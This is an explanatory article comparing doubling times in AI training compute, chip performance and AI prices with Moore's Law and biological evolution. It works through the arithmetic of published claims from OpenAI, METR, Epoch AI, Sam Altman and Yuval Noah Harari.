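# Comparing the Doubling Times of AI Progress, Moore's Law and Biological Evolution

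## Doubling times and the claims made with them

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI* recounts that he revised the figure to every two years in 1975. This trend is called Moore's Law. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now compare it with the growth of AI, which by some measures doubles every few months, and with biological evolution, where brains and genomes took millions of years to double. They usually make these comparisons to argue that AI will soon be far more capable than it is now, or that people will have little time to adapt to it.

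A doubling time of seven months could describe a budget, a test result or the length of a task. To judge a claim based on it, a reader needs to know what doubles, in what units, over what period and from what cause, and what conclusion the claimant draws.

### Exponential growth and the doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. In symbols, a quantity that starts at x₀ reaches

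x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

after a time t, where e is about 2.718 and r is the log growth rate: the change in the quantity's natural logarithm per unit of time. Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate of r. Take the logarithm of the later one, subtract the logarithm of the earlier one, and divide by the time between them.

The doubling time T is the time at which e^(rT) equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives rT = ln 2, and so

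T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

With T in years, the quantity grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/T), so a doubling time of two years means a factor of 1.41, or 41% growth, a year. Tenfold growth a year is a log growth rate of 2.30, which gives a doubling time of 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months. For a quantity that shrinks, such as a falling price, r is negative and the same arithmetic gives a halving time.

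On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long while and then shoots upward. The apparent bend is meaningless, because it moves when the vertical axis is rescaled. A log chart removes the bend by giving equal ratios equal distances on the vertical axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the growth equation gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. Researchers therefore fit a straight line to the logarithms of their data and calculate the doubling time from its slope. If the points curve upward on a log chart, growth is faster than exponential, and if they curve downward, it is slower.

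The table converts some of the most common figures. The two in days come from METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. They are doubling times for the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half of the time.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Factor a year | Log growth rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
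| Components on a chip, Moore's 1975 figure | 2 years | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Moore's Law in its popular form | 18 months | 0.67 | 1.59 | 0.46 |
| AI time horizon, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.86 | 3.6 | 1.29 |
| AI time horizon, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.79 | 6.9 | 1.94 |
| Computation in the largest AI training runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 3.53 | 11.5 | 2.45 |

### Comparing two rates

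The doubling time T is ln 2 divided by the log growth rate r, so the ratio of two doubling times is the inverse of the ratio of their log growth rates. For example, a quantity that doubles every 130.8 days has 1.5 times the log growth rate of one that doubles every 196.5 days.

The yearly growth factors, 6.9 and 3.6, give a different ratio, about 1.9, which is a poor measure of relative speed because it depends on the choice of a year. Over five years, the first quantity's growth factor is about 25 times the second's, but over one month it is only about 5% larger. A long enough period can therefore make the faster trend look overwhelmingly faster. The ratio of the log growth rates is 1.5 over any period.

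Published comparisons do not all measure the speed of progress in the same way. When METR changed its set of test tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and it described progress as "20% more rapid". The doubling time fell by about 20%, but the log growth rate rose by 26% and the yearly growth factor by 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9. The uncertainty is also proportionally larger for the yearly factor. METR's interval for the newer estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to yearly factors from 10.7 down to 4.8.

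Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, has used both conventions within a few months, dividing yearly factors in one comparison and log growth rates in another. In November 2026, on a page headed *Our latest work*, it reported that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, and summed this up as "nearly twice as much". That is roughly the ratio of the yearly factors, 1.8, while the ratio of the log growth rates is 1.6. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI's September study found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, 18 times faster than the price of lithium batteries. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is a yearly factor of 1.15. Dividing the log rates gives 18, while dividing the yearly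 factors would have given 11.

Percentages can mislead when changes are this large. The same study found that prices at first fell by 66% a quarter and two years later by 32%. The halving time almost tripled, from just under two months to nearly five and a half, though the percentage drop only halved.

### Four published claims

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) set the pattern for claims about doubling times in AI. OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. In the largest training runs, it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold, while a two-year doubling time would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that, as long as the trend lasted, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day.

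The growth estimate is not very sensitive to errors in the data. OpenAI aimed to get each system's total right only to within a factor of two or three. Growth of 300,000-fold is 18.2 doublings. If the last system's total were three times too high, there would still have been 16.6 doublings, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 months to about 3.7.

OpenAI's figure for Moore's Law changed more than its figure for AI training compute. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI trends, preserves an earlier wording of the same announcement, with doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's Law, and a twelvefold rise under Moore's Law instead of a sevenfold one. The revision raised the ratio between the two growth rates from about 5 to about 7, mostly because OpenAI used a longer doubling period for Moore's Law. The comparison also depends on the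 years covered. In a later addendum, OpenAI traced training compute back to 1959 and found that it had doubled roughly every two years until 2012, keeping pace with Moore's Law for half a century.

The two trends also count different things. Moore's figure is for components on one chip, while a training run can use thousands of chips. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and only partly to better hardware. The comparison supports the claim that AI developers' use of computation was growing faster than chips were improving, but it does not show that AI technology was improving seven times as fast as chip technology.

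Seven years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the comparison using prices. In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this trend "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's Law, which he gave as "2x every 18 months". In log growth rates, the AI trend is five times as fast. TechRadar objected that Moore's own figure was two years, but using that figure strengthens Altman's claim by raising the ratio to 6.6.

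Altman supported his general rate of tenfold a year with only one example, a 150-fold drop in the price per token (the fragment of text in which AI companies bill) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Even if a full 18 months passed, that is about 28-fold a year, nearly three times his general rate. The example also compares two different models, so it does not strictly measure the price of one fixed level of ability. Other estimates vary widely. The literature review in *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Tenfold is a reasonable round number for a trend with no single rate. Altman concluded that cheaper AI leads to much more use of it, and he saw no reason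 for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

A month after Altman's post, METR (2025) announced "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'", in which the length of the tasks that AI systems can do doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This length, called the time horizon, is measured in human working time. METR wanted to know when AI systems would be able to carry out long projects on their own. It used Moore's name because the trend is a straight line on a log chart, and did not claim that the same forces produce it.

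Comparisons between AI and biological evolution are usually looser. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine *Noema*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari placed today's AI at its "amoeba stage". He said organic evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to dinosaurs, mammals and humans, but AI may reach its dinosaur stage in 20 years "because digital evolution is far, far faster than organic evolution". At a London festival in 2023, he had given 10 or 20 years for AI and "hundreds of thousands of years" for organic evolution, according to *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023). His two figures for organic evolution differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

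Neither version of Harari's claim includes a quantity that doubles. Harari gives the time elapsed between two stages, and converting that to a doubling time requires choosing a quantity and counting its doublings. For example, an animal of several tonnes has something like 10¹⁵ cells, which is about 50 doublings from a single cell. Over two billion years, that is one doubling every 40 million years. Genome size would give a different answer, and neither quantity has an obvious counterpart in a chatbot.

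The broad claim still holds. AI developers replace their models within months, while species change over many thousands of years, so AI would be faster by almost any measure. But Harari's conclusion that people will not have time to adapt depends on the 10 or 20 years, and the age of the dinosaurs is not evidence for that figure.

### Proxies

Almost everyone who makes these comparisons cares about how capable AI is becoming, not about arithmetic operations or cell counts for their own sake. Nobody can measure capability directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. People who study human evolution similarly use brain volume as a proxy for intelligence. OpenAI explained that, of the three factors it thought drove AI forward, new algorithms and data were hard to track, while computation could be counted. It considered the amount of computation used for a single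 model the number "most likely to correlate" with how powerful the best models were.

An appendix to the same post shows why training compute is a poor measure of a result's importance. It lists notable results that needed little computation, among them *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than the 0.117 needed for an image-recognition network that OpenAI used as a worked example, though the transformer mattered more.

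Proxies closer to the target also have gaps. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike much paid work, they have clear success criteria and can be done by a newcomer with no background in the project.

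A proxy can also rank cases correctly without being proportional to what it measures. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so resources that double every few months produce linear gains in intelligence. Altman's case for explosive growth relies on another observation, that the economic value of each such gain rises faster than exponentially, but the post offers no data for this.

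Moore's Law has less of this problem because anyone with a chip's design can count its components. But people who buy computers want speed and low prices, and the component count is a proxy for those.

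## Moore's Law: transistors, chips and the price of computing

Moore's Law began as a prediction about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components makes each one cheaper, because more of them share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins the whole chip, and beyond a certain size the losses outweigh the savings. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which changes over time. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975.

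According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, and extended it for ten years. The line gave one doubling a year. He expected cost to change more slowly, falling to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months.

Ten years later the prediction had held up, and Moore (1975) explained why in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or 16 doublings in 16 years. Chip area had grown 20-fold, and finer lines allowed 32 times as many components per unit of area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit design, which used less of the surface for insulation and wiring.

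Moore expected area and line width to keep improving but thought design could add another factor of four at most, because the best memory chips had almost no wasted space. Area and line width alone had produced a 640-fold gain, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He predicted that the trend would slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore changed what he counted as well as the doubling rate. In 1965 he counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he counted them on the most complex chips sold.

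### Why smaller transistors were once better in every way

Moore noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into design rules known as Dennard scaling. Suppose a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor k of about 1.4, and designers lower the voltage by the same factor.

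1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, or half, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, falls by k. The voltage V also falls by k, so the charge that must flow to switch it, CV, falls by k².
3. The current falls by k. Switching time is charge divided by current, so it falls by k, and the chip's clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. The energy of each switch is proportional to CV² and falls by k³, to about 0.35 of its old value.
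5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. It falls by k³/k = k², or by half, for each transistor.

If twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half the power, that area gives off the same heat as before. If a finished silicon wafer also costs about the same, each transistor costs half as much. Buyers got more transistors, higher speed, lower energy use and lower prices from the same change, so for decades it hardly mattered which of them people meant by Moore's Law.

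Leakage current limited how far designers could lower a chip's supply voltage. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, and a little current leaks through even when it is off. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast. Lowering the threshold by roughly 60 to 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a large share of a chip's power, and supply voltages, which had fallen from 5 volts to little more than 1, almost stopped falling.

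The table shows what one generation of shrinking does in each case. Every number is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock still rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

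If heat per unit of chip area doubles with each generation, chips soon become impossible to cool. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to processors with two cores, which run two streams of work in parallel at a moderate clock speed. Transistors kept shrinking, but each new generation brought only part of the old benefits.

### Nordhaus's price series

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard amount of calculation from 1850, when clerks worked by hand, to 2006. This is a far longer period than Moore's Law covers. His unit is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

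No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus joined several. He used addition speed for the early machines, a formula that combines calculation time with memory for computers up to about 1975, and benchmark programs after that. To measure cost, he added a machine's running expenses to a yearly charge for its purchase price and adjusted the total for inflation.

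Joining tests in this way could let errors build up over a trillionfold change. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on the joined index.

The price of calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion over the whole period, an average of one halving every 3.6 years, but few decades were close to that average. Before 1945 the price barely moved in his statistical fit. It then halved about every year and a half until 1965, slowed to a halving every 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, and sped up to one every 11 months over the next decade. The rapid fall began with vacuum tubes, more than ten years before the first chips, so Moore's Law cannot be its only cause.

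Nordhaus's series leaves out software, and he thought it probably understates progress, because modern machines do things that no clerk could do at any price. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell 23% a year, measured as a log rate, while his series fell 50% to 58%. He attributed the difference partly to the official method, which priced a computer's parts instead of the work it did.

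Nordhaus also found that performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's Law from 1982 to 2001. He took the law to be a doubling every 18 months and attributed that figure to Moore, but the figure in Moore's 1975 paper is two years. The 18-month figure is usually attributed to David House, an Intel colleague, who was estimating chip performance and so counted faster transistors as well as more of them. Against Moore's own figure, the gap would be nearly 30 percentage points.

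### Doubling times since the quantities separated

| Quantity | Doubling time, earlier period | Doubling time, recent period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 year (1959–1975) | 2.3 years (1975–2026) |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.4 years (1959–1975) | about 4 years (2016–2025) |
| Transistors per dollar | 1.4 years (1990–2004) | about 7 years (2016–2025) |
| Clock speed | 2.5 years (1990s to 2000–2006) | about 20 years (2005–2026) |
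| Operations per unit of energy | 1.6 years (1946–2009) | 1.7 years (2016–2025) |
| Computation per dollar | 1.1 years (1995–2006) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) |

The recent doubling time for transistors per chip is based on Moore's 1975 memory chip, which had about 65,000 components, and NVIDIA's Rubin, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI. NVIDIA says Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. Counting only one die lengthens the doubling time to 2.4 years. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a 2024 chip that has 4 trillion transistors and takes up most of a silicon wafer. Using that chip instead of Rubin shortens the doubling time to 1.9 years.

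Clock speed has almost stopped improving. Nordhaus mentions a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in late 2005, and the fastest desktop processors now peak at about 6 GHz.

The earlier figure for transistors per dollar is a proxy, taken from a US government semiconductor price index that Nordhaus cites and that is meant to hold quality constant. The three figures for 2016 to 2025 come from comparing two NVIDIA chips, the P100 (2016) and the GB300 (2025).

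Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, in 2025 dollars, and performs about 200 times as well. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter numbers. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, which is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

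The transistor count grew much less than performance, from 15.3 billion in the P100 to 208 billion in the GB300, or 13.6-fold. The price rose 5.5-fold, so each dollar buys only 2.5 times as many transistors, a doubling about every seven years. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, compared with 300 for the P100, so performance per watt rose about 43-fold.

Moore's 1975 method shows where the 200-fold gain came from. The P100 was a single die of 610 square millimetres. The GB300 has two, each close to 858 square millimetres, the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. It therefore has about 2.8 times as much silicon, with 4.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre. The remaining factor of about 15 came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. NVIDIA added units that only multiply matrices, the main operation in AI, and circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers,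 which need far fewer transistors per multiplication. Moore expected design to stop contributing after 1975, but in AI chips it has contributed more than either larger area or finer lines.

Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold across the whole market each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years), the same as for this pair. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

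### Memory and the Inference Performance Index

A chip's performance depends on memory speed as well as peak arithmetic speed. For each token a language model writes, the chip must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier text from memory. If the memory is too slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

NVIDIA's H200 shows the effect of memory alone. It has the same die as the earlier H100 and no additional arithmetic capacity, according to the investment firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, yet it runs one well-known language model up to 1.9 times as fast. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 against 80 for the H100, and memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35.

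Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. An Epoch AI analysis, republished by the circuit-board supplier ALLPCB, found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI hardware doubled about every four years, while computing performance doubled every 2.3 years. Gains in peak speed therefore overstate how much faster chips have become at tasks limited by memory.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of chip performance on one such task. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. In the workload, described in the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an AI agent has already stored a context of 262,000 tokens, and each request adds about 1,000 new ones. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. By this measure one GB300 equals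 eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI's estimates of growth in the world's total chip capacity depend heavily on how it measures capacity. In the year to mid-2026, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, doubling every five and a half months, while peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, doubling every nine months. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of capacity by the first measure and 50% by the second. Both growth rates include the purchase of more chips, so neither measures how fast the chips themselves improve.

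The index is calculated from specifications, but when Epoch AI tested it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput. The recent eightfold jump from the H200 to the GB300 is unlikely to repeat, since in Epoch AI's model, Rubin is at about 2.2 times the GB300 per chip.

NVIDIA's own figure for the same step is far higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin systems deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 systems on recorded coding sessions. Measuring throughput per chip instead would not close the gap, because a Rubin chip draws more power than a GB300. The two figures come from different workloads and software, and "up to" refers to the most favourable case. A buyer with a different workload could see a gain between the two figures or outside them.

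No new index is likely to settle permanently how chips compare. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes AI agents that differ widely in how much arithmetic they need for each unit of memory and bandwidth, so a different workload would rank the chips differently. Measures of memory can also mislead. Most AI chips use separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but Groq builds memory into the chip itself. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a Groq chip has no high-bandwidth memory but still moves data at 150 terabytes a second.

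### Whether Moore's Law has ended

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said Moore's Law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, disagreed, according to doc.surf's *Moore's law*. Both men had products to sell, and each used the measure that suited his case. Huang, who was defending the prices of new graphics cards, meant that chipmakers could no longer offer twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. Gelsinger was counting transistors in a package, and he expected the number to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030.

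Good evidence on price supports Huang's side. The number of transistors a dollar buys in NVIDIA's top AI chips doubles only about every seven years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

Two things weaken the claim. Computation per dollar on AI chips is still doubling every 1.7 years, slower than in the 1990s but slightly faster than the rate Nordhaus found for 1945 to 1980. Some of the slowdown in price declines also reflects profit margins rather than the technology. Google pays its manufacturing partners close to production cost for its own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that its TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025.

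Gelsinger's forecast requires the number of transistors to double every 2.4 years, and Rubin, with 336 billion, is on course to meet it. The growth now depends partly on joining dies together, but Moore might not have objected, since he suggested in 1965 that it could prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages. Rising cost is a stronger objection. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". NVIDIA's chips fell short of that definition between 2016 and 2025, when the number of transistors doubled every 2.4 years and the price rose 5.5-fold.

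The law has survived partly because people keep adjusting it. Mollick (2006) noted that admirers had called it "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry, although Moore had revised the rate within ten years of proposing it. Chipmakers now need far more researchers than they once did to maintain even the present pace. Clock speed is the one measure for which neither side claims the old trend continues, and since about 2005, programs that cannot divide their work among many cores have gained little from the extra transistors.

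## The cost and computing power of AI measured against Moore's Law

Comparisons between AI and Moore's Law are easiest to check when both are measured in operations or dollars. The two best known concern training compute, which OpenAI compared with Moore's Law in 2018, and the price of using a model. Both trends are several times faster than Moore's Law, but better chips explain only a small part of that speed.

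### Training compute is spending times computation per dollar

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time describes a total, the training compute of one model. Moore's Law, as buyers of computers understand it, describes how much computation a dollar buys. The two are connected by a simple identity:

training compute = spending on the training run × computation per dollar.

Training compute is the product of spending and compute per dollar, so its log growth rate is the sum of theirs. A developer whose chips never improved could still double its training compute every 3.4 months by doubling its spending that often.

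In the early years of OpenAI's trend, researchers used both faster chips and more of them. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 trillion. The chips were about five times as fast, and researchers used more than ten times as many.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, has current figures for the total and for both factors.

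| Quantity | Factor a year | Doubling time | Log growth rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 1.61 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 1.25 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.40 |
| Moore's Law, 1975 figure | 1.41 | 2 years | 0.35 |

The growth factors for spending and chip performance per dollar multiply to 5.2, close to the estimated fivefold growth in total computing power. Spending accounts for about three quarters of the log growth rate and better chips for the rest. Only chip performance per dollar is in the same kind of unit as Moore's Law, and it grows at nearly the same pace. Moore's doubling time of two years is within Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for that measure.

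The split is approximate, because the estimates cover different years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their cost model covers staff and energy as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Combining these two figures lowers the share of compute growth that comes from spending to about 60%. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the growing number of chips in training clusters has probably been the most important driver of compute growth since 2018, with longer training runs and better hardware also contributing.

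Spending cannot keep growing indefinitely at the rate needed to double training compute every 3.4 months. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and it expected cost to limit the trend eventually. If chips had improved at Moore's rate, hardware spending would have had to rise eightfold a year to sustain the trend, increasing the cost of a cluster from $5 million to about $180 billion in five years. Training compute has grown more slowly since 2020, at fivefold a year.

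Even at fivefold a year, training compute grows faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if both trends continued, the largest training runs would have to double their share of new chips every year. Company budgets are also growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

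Epoch AI bases the fivefold rate on estimates of each model's training compute. The largest is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, the growth rate would not change, but if only the newest ones were too high, the trend would look too steep. Fivefold annual growth amounts to a 10,000-fold rise since 2020. If the latest totals were all five times too high, the true rise would be 2,000-fold and the doubling time 6.3 months instead of 5.2. Even then, training compute would double almost four times as often as Moore's Law predicts for transistor counts.

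### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers have also improved algorithmic efficiency, which means their methods need less compute to reach the same level of performance. Moore's Law has no equivalent, because it tracks the number of transistors on a chip, which does not depend on the program the chip runs.

Comparing the performance of old and new models requires a measure that works for both. Most benchmarks are too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, reaching 50% when the two are equal.

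They then related capability to training compute F with the equation

C = k · ln F + b.

Here k is the capability gained per unit of ln F, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise b, so a model can reach the same C with a smaller F.

1. Find k from models that share one training recipe and differ in size, so that only compute changes. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave an average k of 0.168.
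2. Calculate b for the other models and measure how fast it rises among those that set new records for capability. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Work out how far ln F can fall in a year while C stays the same. The answer is 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.8, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.8, about six.

Sixfold progress a year corresponds to a halving time of 4.6 months. The uncertainty is very large, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold, because k is in an exponent and its estimated value differs across the three LLaMA generations. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies fourfold progress a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. A low k means compute adds little capability, so the equation attributes more of the observed gains to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also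 assumed that k is the same for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When Ho and colleagues fitted the trend to the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

Other estimates fall on both sides of sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three lower ones: Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* gave threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

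The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The older threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes the later stages and tracks the resources developers need to match a level of ability that someone has already reached. Matching an earlier model can be easier than going first, partly because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version thought MIRI's figure was too high, since newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and test questions end up in training data over time, but agreed that threefold was too low.

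The sixfold figure and Epoch AI's compute trend together show roughly how much each source of progress contributes. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability a year, and better algorithms add 0.30. Chips that do 49% more computation per dollar each year account for 0.07 of the 0.57 total, about an eighth. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the yearly gain in capability would remain even if chips stopped improving, provided that budgets kept growing.

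### The price of a fixed level of performance

Training compute measures how much computation developers use to train a model, but users care more about the price of a given amount of help. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), the Epoch AI study that is the source of the 13-fold yearly fall, compares that price with the price history of other technologies. It measures the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score.

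Emberson and Roodman used five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at different dates since 2023 and tracked how the cost fell. Comparing costs at the same score avoids the weakness of Altman's example, which compared the price per token of two models with different abilities.

One of the five is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on it in January 2025 at an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That decline, roughly 80-fold a year, is unusually steep.

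Across all five benchmarks, prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price is left after a year (0.53⁴), a roughly 13-fold drop. Prices fell fastest in mathematics, by 50% to 52% a quarter, and more slowly on the game-based puzzles, by 39% to 43%. Depending on the benchmark, the price halved every 2.8 to 4.2 months, so the slowest halving took about 50% longer than the fastest.

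The study's yearly factor is 1.51 for computing from 1940 to 2001 and 1.84 for DNA sequencing. The table converts these and the other comparisons into halving times.

| Technology | Yearly fall in price | Halving time | AI's log rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.84-fold | 14 months | 4 |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 20 months | 6 |
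| Lithium batteries, 1991–2024 | 1.15-fold | 5 years | 18 |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 1.05-fold | 15 years | 54 |

Roodman and Bye's statement that AI is getting cheaper "six times faster than compute" is a ratio of log growth rates. The natural logarithm of 13 (2.56) divided by that of 1.51 (0.41) is 6.2. In the 20 months that computing once took to halve in price, the price of AI performance halves about 6.2 times, making it about 74 times cheaper.

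### What the computing series leaves out

Roodman and Bye write that AI seems to be getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology has, but they compare it with only four others. The comparison with computing is also uneven, because it sets the price of arithmetic against the price of an AI model's answer. The price of an answer falls when chips get cheaper, when a model needs less arithmetic for the same answer, and when sellers accept a smaller margin.

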